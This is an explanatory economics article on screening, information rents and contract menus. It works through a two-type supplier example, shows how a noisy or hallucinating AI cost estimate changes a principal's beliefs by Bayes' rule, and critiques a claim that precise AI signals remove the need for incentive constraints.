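# Screening and adverse selection when an AI system supplies a noisy signal of the agent's type

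## Hidden types, contract menus and information rents

A manufacturer that buys a machined part from an outside supplier knows what the part is worth to its own business, but seldom knows what it costs the supplier to make. The supplier does know, and has a reason to keep quiet, since a buyer who believes the cost is high will pay more. Governments face the same problem. Laffont and Martimort's textbook *The Theory of Incentives I* (2001) gives the example of the US Department of Defense, which buys from the military industry without knowing its exact costs.

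Buyers try to narrow the gap by estimating the cost themselves, which purchasing departments call should-cost analysis. McKinsey's *Find cost opportunities with today's should-cost analysis* recommends building the estimate from the bottom up, one cost driver at a time. AI products now do part of this work. For instance, the software vendor aPriori says its tool gives every buyer "a clear picture of what a part should cost".

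If such an estimate is good but sometimes wrong, the buyer might simply offer a price that just covers the estimated cost, or it might still have to write its contracts around what only the supplier knows. Lenders, insurers, employers and sellers face the same choice when an AI system scores a borrower's risk, a driver's safety, an applicant's ability or a customer's willingness to pay. Judging what the estimate changes requires knowing how the buyer would contract without it.

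### The parties and what they know

In economics, the principal is the party that offers a contract, and the agent is the party that accepts or refuses it. The agent's type is the hidden characteristic that matters to the contract, such as a supplier's cost. Adverse selection means the losses that arise because the agent knows its type and the principal does not. Moral hazard is a separate problem in which the principal cannot see what the agent does, such as how hard an employee works.

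*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) shows how large these losses can be. In its example, the quality of used cars runs evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality and buyers value it at one and a half times its quality, so every car should change hands. But buyers cannot tell the cars apart, so all cars sell at a single price p, and only owners who value their cars at less than p will sell. The average quality on offer is then at most p/2, which buyers value at no more than three quarters of p. Buyers therefore refuse to pay any price, and no car is sold. Akerlof saw the same mechanism in medical insurance for people over 65. As the premium rises, the people who still buy are increasingly those who are sure to need it. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001), explaining the Nobel prize that Akerlof shared that year, called the article probably the most important single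 contribution to the economics of information.

Akerlof's buyers can only name one price for every car. A principal who can vary the quantity as well as the payment can offer a menu, a set of contracts from which the agent chooses one, and design it so that the choice reveals the agent's type. This is called screening. Successful screening leads different types to choose different contracts (separation). If all types choose the same contract, the result is pooling.

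### The benchmark with a known cost

The standard model has two types of agent. Suppose one type produces each unit of the good at a cost of 2 and the other at a cost of 4, and the principal's prior is that the two are equally likely. Suppose also that the principal values q units at S(q) = 10q − q²/2. The marginal value of a further unit is then S′(q) = 10 − q, which falls as q rises.

The agent first learns its cost, and the principal then makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. The agent can reject the offer and earn zero, or accept it, in which case the parties carry out the contract. A court can observe the quantity and the payment and enforces both.

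If the principal could see the agent's cost, it would buy until the last unit was worth exactly what it cost to make. That means 8 units from the low-cost agent (10 − q = 2) and 6 from the high-cost agent (10 − q = 4). The principal must still pay each type enough that accepting is at least as good as refusing, which is the participation constraint. It would therefore pay only the cost of production, 16 for the 8 units and 24 for the 6, leaving both types with zero profit. The 8 units are worth 48 to the principal and the 6 are worth 42, so it would earn 32 from a low-cost agent and 18 from a high-cost one, an average of 25. This is the first-best, the best outcome if the type were known.

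### Why the low-cost agent pretends

When the principal cannot observe the agent's cost and offers the same two contracts as a menu, the agent can choose either 8 units for a payment of 16 or 6 units for 24. The high-cost agent would lose 16 on the 8-unit contract, so it chooses the 6-unit contract, as the principal intends, and breaks even. The low-cost agent would break even on the 8-unit contract meant for it, but it can make 6 units for 12 and collect 24, a profit of 12. It therefore also chooses the 6-unit contract, and the principal earns 18 from either type.

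For a menu to separate the types, each type must prefer the contract meant for it to the one meant for the other type. This requirement is the incentive constraint. Write the low-cost agent's contract as Q units for a payment T, and the high-cost agent's as q units for a payment t. The menu then has to meet four conditions:

- T − 2Q ≥ t − 2q (the low-cost agent does not want the high-cost contract)
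- t − 4q ≥ T − 4Q (the high-cost agent does not want the low-cost contract)
- T − 2Q ≥ 0 (the low-cost agent accepts)
- t − 4q ≥ 0 (the high-cost agent accepts)

Only two of these conditions restrict the principal. If the high-cost agent at least breaks even on its contract, a low-cost agent who takes the same contract makes a profit, because its cost is 2 lower on every unit. The low-cost agent will therefore always accept a contract, so the third condition holds automatically. The second condition does not restrict the principal either, because only low-cost agents have a reason to misreport their costs, as the finished menu will confirm.

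The other two conditions bind, meaning that they hold with equality in the best menu. If either were slack, the principal could lower a payment and both agents would still accept their intended contracts. So the high-cost agent receives exactly its cost, t = 4q, and the low-cost agent receives its cost plus what it could have earned by pretending to be the high-cost agent, T = 2Q + 2q. The extra 2q is the information rent, which the agent earns above its outside option because its type is hidden. The rent depends on the quantity in the high-cost agent's contract because the low-cost agent would save 2 on each unit it made while pretending.

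### The second-best menu

The simplest fix keeps the first-best quantities and pays the low-cost agent to reveal its type. The principal raises the payment for 8 units from 16 to 28, which leaves the low-cost agent a rent of 12 and makes it indifferent between the contracts. The principal then earns 20 from a low-cost agent and 18 from a high-cost one. The average is 19, only slightly more than the 18 from pooling.

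The principal can do better by buying less from the high-cost agent. Each unit it removes from that contract lowers the low-cost agent's rent by 2. Each cut also reduces the gains from trade, but the first reduction is very small because the sixth unit was worth hardly more than its cost. The table shows the effect of successive cuts.

| Units in the high-cost contract | Surplus from trade with a high-cost agent | Rent of a low-cost agent | Principal's average earnings |
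|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 18 | 12 | 19 |
| 5 | 17.5 | 10 | 19.75 |
| 4 | 16 | 8 | 20 |
| 3 | 13.5 | 6 | 19.75 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 16 |

Cutting from 6 units to 5 costs 0.5 in lost trade and saves 2 in rent. Cutting from 5 to 4 costs 1.5 and saves another 2. Cutting to 3 would cost 2.5, more than the 2 it saves, so the best quantity is 4. The principal's average earnings are ½(32 − 2q) + ½(6q − q²/2), or 16 + 2q − q²/4, which also peaks at q = 4.

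The best menu is therefore 8 units for 24, or 4 units for 16. The low-cost agent earns 8 from either contract (24 − 16, or 16 − 8) and takes the one meant for it; a tiny extra payment would make it strictly prefer that contract. The high-cost agent breaks even on 4 units and would lose 8 by making 8 units for 24, so the condition set aside earlier holds. The principal earns 24 from the low-cost agent and 16 from the high-cost agent, an average of 20. Total surplus, the principal's earnings plus the agent's, is 32 with the low-cost agent and 16 with the high-cost agent, an average of 24. This is the second-best, the best outcome for the principal when the type is hidden.

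Hiding the cost thus reduces the principal's average earnings from 25 to 20. Of the 5 it loses, 4 goes to the agent as expected rent, since the low-cost agent earns a rent of 8 and appears half of the time. The other 1 is lost because the high-cost agent makes less than the efficient amount. The low-cost agent still makes its efficient 8 units. The high-cost agent doesn't want to imitate it, so cutting its output would save no rent.

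The missing unit of surplus is lost because of the principal's choice of menu. The repaired menu, with 8 and 6 units, kept total surplus at 25, with 19 for the principal and 6 for the agent. Moving to the principal's best menu lowers the agent's surplus by 2 on average and raises the principal's by 1. Laffont and Martimort call this the trade-off between rent extraction and efficiency, and point out that someone who gave equal weight to both parties would care only about the total and would keep the quantities at 8 and 6.

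The menu also requires the principal to commit to it. Once the agent has picked 4 units, the principal knows the cost is 4, and both sides could gain by raising the order to 6 units and sharing the extra surplus of 2. But a low-cost agent who expected this second offer would have more reason to pretend its cost is high. Laffont and Martimort therefore assume both parties can commit to the contract. They also assume a single transaction, since parties who deal repeatedly have other ways to reach efficient trade.

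With two types of agent, a menu of two contracts is as good as any more elaborate arrangement, such as a questionnaire, a long negotiation or a menu with twenty entries. This follows from the revelation principle, which *Optimal Auction Design* (Myerson, 1981) proves for a seller facing bidders whose valuations are unknown. Any workable selling procedure has an equivalent in which each bidder simply reports a valuation and no bidder gains by lying. The seller takes the report, works out how a bidder with that valuation would have played the original game, and imposes the result. If a bidder could profit from a false report, that bidder could also have profited from playing the original game differently, so the original was not in equilibrium.

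### The general rule, and where beliefs enter

The arithmetic follows a rule that holds for other numbers too. Suppose that the principal adds one unit to the high-cost contract. If the agent turns out to have high costs, the principal gains the unit's value less that cost. If the agent turns out to have low costs, the principal pays extra rent equal to the cost difference. At the best quantity the two effects, weighted by their probabilities, cancel:

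S′(q) = high cost + (odds that the agent is low-cost) × (cost difference)

The odds are the probability of a low-cost agent divided by the probability of a high-cost one. In the example they are 1, so 10 − q = 4 + 1 × 2, and q = 4. The principal treats a unit from the high-cost agent as if it cost 6 instead of 4. The extra 2 is the rent that the unit adds for the low-cost agent, weighted by the odds.

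With these payoffs the rule simplifies to q = 6 − 2 × odds. If low-cost agents are rare, the odds are close to zero and the high-cost agent makes nearly its efficient 6 units. At odds of three to one or higher, the high-cost agent makes nothing. The principal then offers a single contract, 8 units for 16, pays no rent, and does without the good whenever the agent has high costs. Laffont and Martimort call this shut-down of the least efficient type.

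The principal's beliefs affect the menu only through those odds. The low-cost agent's quantity is 8 units whatever the odds, and its payment depends on them only because its rent depends on the high-cost quantity. The four conditions do not involve the principal's beliefs, because an agent choosing between two contracts compares only the profit it would earn from each. An AI estimate that arrives before the offer therefore changes the menu only by changing the odds.

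Much of the theory grew out of the seller's version of the problem, in which the customer's taste is hidden. Mussa and Rosen (1978), in *Monopoly and Product Quality*, considered a firm selling to some customers who value quality highly and others who value it less. The firm lowers the quality of its cheap version so that it can charge more for the good one without the first group switching to the cheap one. The size of the reduction depends on the relative numbers of the two groups. Maskin and Riley (1984), in *Monopoly with Incomplete Information*, extended the analysis to quantity discounts and showed that the same mathematics covers an employer setting piece rates for workers whose costs it cannot observe. Their model also allows several rounds of bargaining, provided that the parties care only about the final quantity and payment.

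*Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs* (Baron and Myerson, 1982) studies the case closest to the buyer and the supplier. A regulator sets a firm's price and subsidy according to the cost that the firm reports, under the two familiar restrictions that the firm must not make a loss and must not gain by misreporting. Unlike a private buyer, the regulator takes account of the firm's profit as well as the consumers' benefit.

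Real suppliers come in more than two types. When cost can take any value in a range, a ratio replaces the odds from the two-type case. The ratio is the share of suppliers with lower costs divided by the density of suppliers at this cost. Adding it to the supplier's actual cost gives the virtual cost, and in well-behaved cases the principal buys until marginal value equals virtual cost. *Robust Procurement* (2025) uses this formula for a buyer who has an expert's estimate of the cost distribution but does not trust the expert's confidence in it.

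A buyer may also have no usable beliefs about the supplier's costs. In *Procurement without Priors* (2025), the buyer promises the supplier a fixed share of the goods' value to the buyer and lets the supplier choose the quantity. This guarantees the buyer a definite fraction of the surplus attainable under full information, whatever the supplier's costs. In the running example, a supplier promised half of S(q) would make 6 units at the low cost and 2 at the high cost, leaving the principal with 21 or 9. That is an average of 15, compared with 20 under the menu built on the correct odds.

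## How a noisy signal changes the principal's estimate

Bayes' rule determines how far an AI estimate shifts the odds that the agent is low-cost, and with them the menu.

### Two types

Suppose an AI system labels each supplier "low cost" or "high cost". Its accuracy, the probability that the label matches the true type, is 0.75 for both types, and half of all suppliers have low costs. Out of 200 suppliers, the system labels 75 of the 100 low-cost ones and 25 of the 100 high-cost ones "low cost". Of the 100 suppliers with that label, 75 have low costs, so a principal that sees the label has a posterior, or belief after seeing the signal, of 0.75 that the supplier has low costs.

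In terms of odds, a "low cost" label multiplies the prior odds by accuracy/(1 − accuracy), and a "high cost" label divides them by the same number. With even prior odds, the results are:

| Accuracy | Probability of low cost after a "low cost" label | Odds of low cost | Probability of low cost after a "high cost" label | Odds of low cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 1.5 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 3 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
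| 0.9 | 0.90 | 9 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The odds that the signal is correct grow much faster than its accuracy. A rise in accuracy from 0.9 to 0.99 is an increase of a tenth, but it multiplies the odds by eleven.

The posterior equals the signal's accuracy only when the prior is even. If one supplier in ten has low costs, the prior odds of low cost are 1 to 9, and a "low cost" label with an accuracy of 0.9 multiplies them by 9, which makes them even. Among 1,000 suppliers, the label goes to 90 of the 100 low-cost ones and also to 90 of the 900 high-cost ones. The label therefore lowers the principal's probability that it faces a high-cost supplier from 90% to 50%.

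### The signal as type plus error

AI cost estimates are usually numbers, and real costs vary continuously, so the standard model of the signal is the type plus an error, s = θ + ε. Suppose the principal's prior is that θ is normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ₀². The error ε is also normal, with mean zero and variance σ², and is independent of θ. The signal's precision is 1/σ².

Edmund Phelps brought this model into economics in 1972, with employers who judge job applicants by a test that measures skill imperfectly. *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets* (Aigner and Cain, 1977) sets it out in full. An employer pays each worker their expected skill, which is a weighted average of the worker's own score and their group's average skill. The weight on the score is the test's reliability, the squared correlation between score and skill. Economists still use the formula.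 *Degrees of Devaluation* (2026) models college expansion in India, where a graduate's wage depends more on their group's average when employers have less precise information about the individual.

The weighted average follows from Bayes' rule. The posterior density of a type θ is proportional to its prior density multiplied by the density of the error that would have produced the signal, s − θ. Both densities are normal, so multiplying them adds their exponents:

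−(θ − μ)²/(2σ₀²) − (s − θ)²/(2σ²)

This is a quadratic in θ. Let A = 1/σ₀² + 1/σ² and B = μ/σ₀² + s/σ². Completing the square turns the expression into −(A/2)(θ − B/A)² plus terms that do not involve θ, and that is the exponent of a normal distribution with mean B/A and variance 1/A. Hence:

- posterior mean = w × s + (1 − w) × μ, where w = σ₀²/(σ₀² + σ²)
- posterior variance = 1/(1/σ₀² + 1/σ²)

In *Generative AI and Information Asymmetry*, Zhang and Zhang (2025) derive the same two formulas for AI-generated signals and use them to make a claim about contracts, discussed in the next section.

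The posterior variance is the reciprocal of the summed precisions, 1/σ₀² + 1/σ², so it falls as the error variance σ² shrinks. Its derivative with respect to σ² is σ₀⁴/(σ₀² + σ²)², which equals w², so the benefit of improving the signal depends on how accurate it already is. When σ² is small relative to σ₀², w is close to 1, and removing one unit of error variance removes almost one unit of posterior variance. When σ² is very large, w is close to 0 and the same reduction has almost no effect.

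The value of the signal, s, appears in B but not in A, so it changes the posterior mean but not the posterior variance. A buyer who expected a cost of about 100 revises that expectation more after a signal of 160 than after a signal of 105, but is equally certain in both cases.

Take a buyer whose suppliers' costs average 100 with a standard deviation of 20, and who receives an AI estimate of 120.

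| Standard deviation of the error | Weight on the signal | Buyer's new estimate | Posterior standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.50 | 110 | 14.1 |
| 5.16 | 0.94 | 118.8 | 5.0 |
| 1.00 | 0.998 | 119.95 | 1.0 |

In the top row, the signal is as precise as the prior. It halves the variance, from 400 to 200, but reduces the standard deviation by only about 30%. Cutting the standard deviation to a quarter, from 20 to 5, requires a signal fifteen times as precise as the prior. With an error of 1, the prior hardly matters, and the buyer's uncertainty is about equal to the AI's error.

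The estimate always moves only part of the way towards the signal, so the size of the error also matters for individuals. Onuchic's *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022) compares two groups of workers with the same distribution of skill, one of which takes a noisier test. A worker with an above-average score on the noisier test gets a lower estimate than a worker with the same score on the other test, and a worker with a below-average score gets a higher one. Each group's estimates still average to its true mean, for any prior and any kind of error, as long as the employer applies Bayes' rule with correct beliefs.

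### When a signal leaves the principal less certain

The constant posterior variance depends on the prior and the error both being normal. *A General Derivative Identity for the Conditional Mean Estimator in Gaussian Noise* (Dytso, Poor and Shamai, 2021) keeps the normal error and allows any prior. The posterior variance is then the error variance times the slope of the posterior mean, which is how much the estimate moves when the signal rises by one unit. Only a normal prior makes the estimate a straight line in the signal, with slope w, so the variance is the same for every signal only in that case.

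One of their examples has two equally likely types, and it applies directly to suppliers with costs of 2 or 4. The prior variance is 1. Suppose the signal's error is normal with a standard deviation of 1. A signal of 3, halfway between the costs, gives the buyer no information, so the variance stays at 1. A signal of 4 lowers it to 0.42, and a signal of 5 lowers it to 0.07. The further the signal is from the midpoint, the less likely it is that the more distant cost produced it.

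Even so, the normal formula gives a useful upper limit on the average posterior variance. *Estimation in Gaussian Noise* (2010) proves that, when the error is normal, no prior with the same variance gives a higher average than a normal prior, and only a normal prior reaches the limit. The limit holds because the principal could always use the weighted average above, whose mean squared error depends only on the two variances, and the best estimate cannot do worse. For the suppliers with costs of 2 or 4, the formula gives 0.5 and the true average is about 0.45.

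AI systems also make errors that do not resemble measurement noise. A language model asked to predict what a customer would pay may lose track of that customer's records and produce a plausible figure for somebody else. Lobel, Moreira and Mouchtaki (2025), in *Randomly Wrong Signals*, call this a hallucination. In their model, with a probability called the hallucination rate, the signal is a random draw from the distribution of types, unrelated to this agent. Otherwise it is the agent's type plus normal error. The principal cannot see which case has occurred. Most of the analysis sets the normal error to zero, so the signal is either exactly right or irrelevant.

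Suppose that customers' values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that the hallucination rate is one half. After any signal s, the principal believes that with probability one half the value is exactly s, and that otherwise it could be anything from 0 to 1. The principal cannot tell which from the signal, because correct and hallucinated signals have the same distribution. The principal's estimate is therefore halfway between s and ½. A signal of 1 gives an estimate of 0.75, just as a normal signal with a weight of one half would. But the belief behind the estimate is different, with half of the probability at exactly 1 and very little near 0.75.

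The posterior variance has two parts. The first arises because the signal is a hallucination half of the time, in which case the value has the prior's variance of 1/12. This contributes 1/24, or 0.042. The second arises because the principal does not know whether the signal is a hallucination. The means in the two cases differ by |s − ½|, which adds ¼(s − ½)², or 0.0625 when s = 1. The total at s = 1 is 0.104, above the prior variance of 0.083, so the principal is less certain after seeing this signal than before.

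Only extreme signals raise the variance, those below about 0.09 or above about 0.91, which make up 18% of the total. A signal of ½ cuts the variance to 0.042. If the hallucination rate is below one third, no signal raises the variance in this example.

If hallucinations follow a different distribution from true values, the signal carries some information about whether it is a hallucination. Lobel and colleagues show that the probability of a hallucination is then γg/(γg + (1 − γ)f), where γ is the hallucination rate, g is the density of hallucinated signals at s and f is the density of true values there. Suppose that true values are uniform on [0, 1] and the system tends to hallucinate high values, with density 2s. If the hallucination rate is one half, a signal of 1 is a hallucination with probability two thirds, and a signal of 0.25 with probability one third. So the principal should be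 more sceptical of values that the system is prone to hallucinate.

The signal still reduces the variance on average, however odd its errors. By the law of total variance, the prior variance equals the average posterior variance plus the variance of the posterior means:

- For the hallucinating system, the estimates range evenly from 0.25 to 0.75 and have a variance of 0.021. The average posterior variance is 0.0625, and the two add up to 0.083.
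- For the buyer with normal signals, *Differential Entropy of the Conditional Expectation under Additive Gaussian Noise* (2021) gives the variance of the estimates as σ₀⁴/(σ₀² + σ²). For the three errors in the table above, this is 200, 375 and 399, and the posterior variances are 200, 25 and 1. The sum is 400 each time.

Since the variance of the estimates cannot be negative, the average posterior variance cannot exceed the prior variance. The two are equal only if the signal never moves the estimate. A more precise signal spreads the estimates out and leaves less uncertainty around each one.

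In a supplier pool where one firm in ten has a cost of 2 and the rest have a cost of 4, the prior variance of cost is 0.36. A "low cost" label raises the variance to 1, and a "high cost" label reduces it to 0.05. The "low cost" label appears only 18% of the time, so the average variance after a label is 0.22.

### Which types remain possible

However small the variance of the error, the principal cannot exclude any type, because a normal density is positive everywhere and every type could have produced any given signal. With costs of 2 or 4 and a normal error of variance σ², Bayes' rule gives the odds of a high cost after a signal s as e^(2(s − 3)/σ²). After a signal of 4, the odds are about 7 to 1 if the error has a standard deviation of 1, and about 3,000 to 1 if it is 0.5. At 0.1 they exceed 10⁸⁶ to 1, but a low cost is still possible. A label with an accuracy below 1 also leaves every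 type possible, as does a signal that is sometimes a hallucination drawn from the whole range of types.

If the AI's errors are bounded, even a noisy signal can reveal the supplier's cost exactly. Suppose the AI's estimate is never off by more than 0.9. A low-cost supplier then always gets an estimate between 1.1 and 2.9, and a high-cost supplier always gets one between 3.1 and 4.9, so the buyer always learns the cost. If errors can be as large as 1.5, the ranges overlap. Estimates from 2.5 to 3.5 then leave both types possible, while any other estimate still reveals the cost.

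When types vary continuously, a signal with bounded error can rule out only types far from the estimate. If the estimate of the agent's cost is 120 and the maximum error is 5, the principal knows that the cost is between 115 and 125 but cannot tell 118 from 119. The principal also has to establish that the bound holds. Even if a thousand past estimates were all within 5 of the true cost, the signal could still occasionally have a large error.

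A type that the principal can exclude needs no contract in the menu. A type that is only very unlikely might still accept one.

### What the principal has to know

The principal can use these formulas only if it knows its prior, the size and shape of the AI's error, and, if the system hallucinates, the hallucination rate. Lobel and colleagues assume that the seller and the buyers know all of these, but they also study a seller who knows nothing about the hallucination rate.

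Errors in these inputs can make the principal's estimate much worse. Suppose the buyer in the earlier example believes that the AI's error has a standard deviation of 5.16 when it is really 20. The buyer puts a weight of 0.94 on the signal and thinks the error in its own estimate has a standard deviation of 5, when it is really 18.8. Ignoring the AI would have given 20, and using the correct weight would have given 14.1. A principal that overrates the system this much therefore loses most of the benefit without noticing. The law of total variance does not rule this out, because it describes a principal whose beliefs about the signal are correct.

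The principal can use past outcomes to estimate the weights on the prior and the signal. Aigner and Cain point out that employers can measure a worker's performance after hiring and compare it with the test score. Fitting a line through those pairs gives the weights without separate figures for the prior and the error. The principal can also correct a constant bias once it is known. If a test scores one group ten points too low, the employer can add the ten points back. Unreliability is harder to correct, because no adjustment to the score restores the missing information. It can also differ between groups. Aigner and Cain mention research that found the Scholastic Aptitude Test, used in US college admissions, to be a less reliable guide to college grades for Black students than for white students. A single error variance for all agents would then be wrong for both groups.

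This check works less well when the principal sees outcomes only for the agents it accepted. A lender, for example, learns whether its borrowers repaid but not whether the applicants it turned away would have.

If the error is normal with a known variance, the principal can estimate the agent's type without knowing the prior. Dytso and colleagues discuss an identity, which the statistician Herbert Robbins credited to Maurice Tweedie, in which the posterior mean equals the signal plus the error variance times the slope of the logarithm of the signals' density. The principal can estimate that density from past signals. In the example with an error of 20, signals have a mean of 100 and a variance of 800, so the slope at 120 is −20/800. Multiplying it by the error variance of 400 gives −10, and the estimate is 110, as before. The buyer needs to know the error variance but doesn't need to observe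 any true costs.

Many AI systems report their signal as a probability. A system is calibrated if its probabilities match the frequencies, so that nine in ten of the suppliers it gives a 0.9 chance of low costs do have low costs. The principal can then use the figure as its posterior, provided that it has no other information and that its suppliers resemble those on whom the developer checked the system. If half the suppliers in the developer's pool had low costs but only one in ten in the principal's pool does, a reported 0.9 corresponds to a probability of one half, by the calculation at the start of this section. A system calibrated in one market is therefore not calibrated in a market with different prior odds unless the principal corrects for the difference.

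## The claim that precise AI signals make incentive constraints unnecessary

If an AI estimate of the agent's type is always right, the principal does not need a menu. The buyer can offer each supplier only the first-best contract for its cost, 8 units for 16 or 6 units for 24. Incentive constraints keep an agent from preferring a contract meant for another type, so with a single offer only the participation constraint remains. The buyer pays no rent and earns 25 on average instead of 20.

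At its strongest, the claim extends this to signals that are merely very good. Suppose the buyer treats a label as certain and makes the one offer that suits the labelled type. Two kinds of mistake follow:

- A high-cost supplier labelled "low cost" refuses 8 units for 16, on which it would lose 16, and the buyer misses a trade worth 18.
- A low-cost supplier labelled "high cost" accepts 6 units for 24 and keeps a profit of 12. The buyer earns 18 from it instead of 32.

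If the label has accuracy a, the buyer earns 9 + 16a on average. That is 21 at an accuracy of 0.75, 23.4 at 0.9, 24.84 at 0.99 and 25 with a perfect label. Below an accuracy of about 0.69, the buyer would do better to ignore the label and offer the second-best menu, which earns 20. A buyer whose label is 99% accurate could reasonably decide that the remaining 0.16 is not worth the trouble of designing a menu.

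That argument concerns how much the incentive constraints cost, while Zhang and Zhang make a more ambitious one about whether the constraints apply at all.

### The separation proposition and its proof

Zhang and Zhang's February 2025 paper adds an AI signal, equal to the agent's type plus an error, to a standard principal-agent model. Both parties are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about their average payoff. The errors are independent, the principal knows their variance, and the agent cannot manipulate the signal, though a later result covers agents who can. According to the paper's separation proposition, a precise enough signal lets the principal give different types different contracts.

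The proof has four steps:

1. The principal updates its prior by Bayes' rule and reaches the posterior variance derived in the previous section.
2. As the variance of the error goes to zero, so does the posterior variance, and the principal's belief closes in on the agent's true type.
3. In the limit, the principal offers each type its own contract "without requiring incentive compatibility constraints".
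4. When the error is small but positive, the incentive constraints return. The principal then works with intervals of types, and the width of an interval is proportional to the variance of the error.

All three steps are correct, but step 3 describes a principal who knows the type, which is the textbook first-best. Any perfect source of information would give the same result, whether or not it was an AI system. The distinctive part of the claim concerns signals just short of perfect precision, and for those Zhang and Zhang themselves bring the constraints back. So the proof does not show that some finite level of precision makes the constraints unnecessary.

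Incentive constraints can be unnecessary when the signal is perfect but necessary at every lower level of accuracy. If the buyer offers the two first-best contracts as a menu, a low-cost supplier gains 12 by pretending to be high-cost, whether the buyer's label is 75% or 99.9% accurate. A more accurate label means the buyer is less often unsure which type it faces, but it doesn't reduce the gain from pretending.

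The claim is easier to defend with the intervals in step 4, at least if the AI's errors have a known maximum. Suppose the buyer wants 10 units and is certain that a supplier's unit cost lies between 115 and 125. It can skip the menu and pay 125 per unit. Every supplier in the interval accepts, and even the one with the lowest cost earns a rent of only 100 on an order of 1,250. The rent is at most the width of the interval times the quantity, so if the maximum error were 0.5 instead of 5, it would be at most 10. The incentive constraints still exist, but the buyer loses little by ignoring them.

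### Variance or standard deviation

How quickly that cost falls depends on how the interval's width relates to the error. Zhang and Zhang make the width proportional to the variance. But the standard deviation is the natural choice because it measures how far the estimate typically lies from the true type and is in the same units as the type.

If the interval's width equals the variance of the error, the width depends on the units. Suppose the error has a standard deviation of 10 cents. For a buyer who keeps accounts in dollars, the variance is 0.01 and the interval is one cent wide. For a buyer who keeps them in cents, the variance is 100 and the interval is one dollar wide. A constant of proportionality could correct for the units, but it could not fix a second problem, which appears as the signal improves. The table assumes normal errors and a prior much wider than the error, so the posterior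 standard deviation is about the same as the error's.

| Standard deviation of the error | Width equal to the variance | Chance that the interval holds the true type | Width of four standard deviations | Chance that the interval holds the true type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 38% | 4 | 95% |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 4% | 0.4 | 95% |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.4% | 0.04 | 95% |

If the width of the principal's interval is proportional to the signal's variance, the interval shrinks faster than the typical error, so the true type falls outside it more often as the signal becomes more precise. Multiplying every width by a constant only delays this. If the width is proportional to the standard deviation, the probability that the interval contains the true type is the same at every level of precision.

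The choice of rule also changes how much a more precise signal reduces the agent's rent. If the principal pays enough to cover every type in the interval, the largest possible rent is proportional to the interval's width. Cutting the standard deviation of the error to a tenth would then cut that rent to a hundredth under Zhang and Zhang's rule, but only to a tenth under the corrected one. Even the corrected rule leaves out 5% of agents when the errors are normal, and no finite interval can include every type.

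### Agents who choose by the signal

A second problem is that, when the constraints return, Zhang and Zhang describe agents as choosing contracts according to the signal. An agent knows its own type, so the AI's estimate matters to it only through the offers it receives.

Suppose the AI wrongly labels a high-cost supplier "low cost", and the buyer offers 8 units for 16. If the supplier relied on the label, it would calculate its cost as 2 × 8 = 16, expect to break even and accept. But its real cost is 32, so it refuses. A low-cost supplier with a "high cost" label would similarly think it was breaking even on 6 units for 24, when it was making 12. A model in which agents choose by the signal therefore leaves out both the trades lost and the rents created by wrong labels. These two losses kept the buyer's earnings below 25 at the start of this section, so omitting them makes separation look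 easier than it is.

Zhang and Zhang also give a derivative for how the information rent responds to the signal, but its printed sign contradicts their description in words. The example shows that the rent falls as accuracy rises. When the buyer makes one offer per label, a low-cost supplier earns 12 if the label is wrong and nothing if it is right, so its expected rent is 12 × (1 − a), where a is the signal's accuracy.

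### The simulation

Zhang and Zhang also simulate a market with agents of high, medium and low ability and AI signals that are about 80% accurate. The signals raise the effort of high-ability agents from 0.7525 to 0.9990, or about a third, and lower the share of low-ability agents among those selected by 2.2 percentage points. Both changes are in the direction the theory predicts, though the second is small given how accurate the signals are.

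The profit results are harder to accept. Zhang and Zhang's table shows the principal's profit falling from 2.97 to 2.77 with high-ability agents and from 0.68 to 0.20 with medium-ability ones, although they write that it improves. If the extra effort raises output, the principal must be paying out more than the gain.

A signal can lower the principal's earnings from some types and still raise its overall average. In the supplier example, a buyer with a 75% accurate label stops buying from high-cost suppliers labeled "low cost". With the best contracts for each label, its average earnings from high-cost suppliers drop from 16 to 13.3, but its earnings from low-cost suppliers rise from 24 to 29.3, and its overall average rises from 20 to 21.3. A principal with correct beliefs can always ignore a free signal and offer its old menu, so its overall average should never fall. For Zhang and Zhang's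 statement to hold, a gain on low-ability agents, or from selecting fewer of them, would have to outweigh the losses on both other types.

The separation proposition concerns what happens as the signal's error shrinks towards zero. The simulation cannot test it, because Zhang and Zhang report results only at 80% accuracy. A proper test would raise the accuracy in steps, perhaps from 80% to 99.9%. At each step it would compare the principal's profit from one contract per label with its profit from the best menu, letting agents choose according to their true ability.

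### Other economists on the end of hidden information

The broader idea is older than generative AI. Writing in Cato Unbound (2015), an online debate journal, the economists Tyler Cowen and Alex Tabarrok suggested that the age of asymmetric information might be over, since buyers and sellers now often know about as much as each other. They pointed to Akerlof's own example, used cars. Americans bought 40.5 million used cars in 2012 and 14.5 million new ones, which is hard to reconcile with a market full of lemons, and they credited odometer laws and services that sell a car's repair history. They expected better information to reduce the need for older remedies, such as paying unusually high wages so that workers whom the employer seldom observes will fear losing their jobs.

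A thriving market shows that buyers know enough for trade to take place, but not that incentive constraints are unnecessary. Trade also takes place under the second-best menu, where the buyer pays rent and orders too little from the high-cost supplier. Cowen and Tabarrok accepted part of this point in the title of their 2015 follow-up in Cato Unbound, *Symmetric Information Won't Be Perfect*.

Jeffrey Ely, an economic theorist, raised a different objection in Cato Unbound's *Let's Hope Not* (2015). Ely agreed that technology was producing better information but denied that this made information more symmetric. A party with exclusive information can extract a rent from it, much as a monopolist does, and new technology may change who has it.

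*Inverse selection* (Brunnermeier, Lamba and Segura-Rodriguez, 2026) models an insurance market in which the customer knows their own lifestyle but the insurer does not. Neither observes a second trait, the customer's physical vulnerability to illness. But the insurer knows from its data how closely the two traits are correlated, so it understands better than the customer what a given lifestyle implies about risk.

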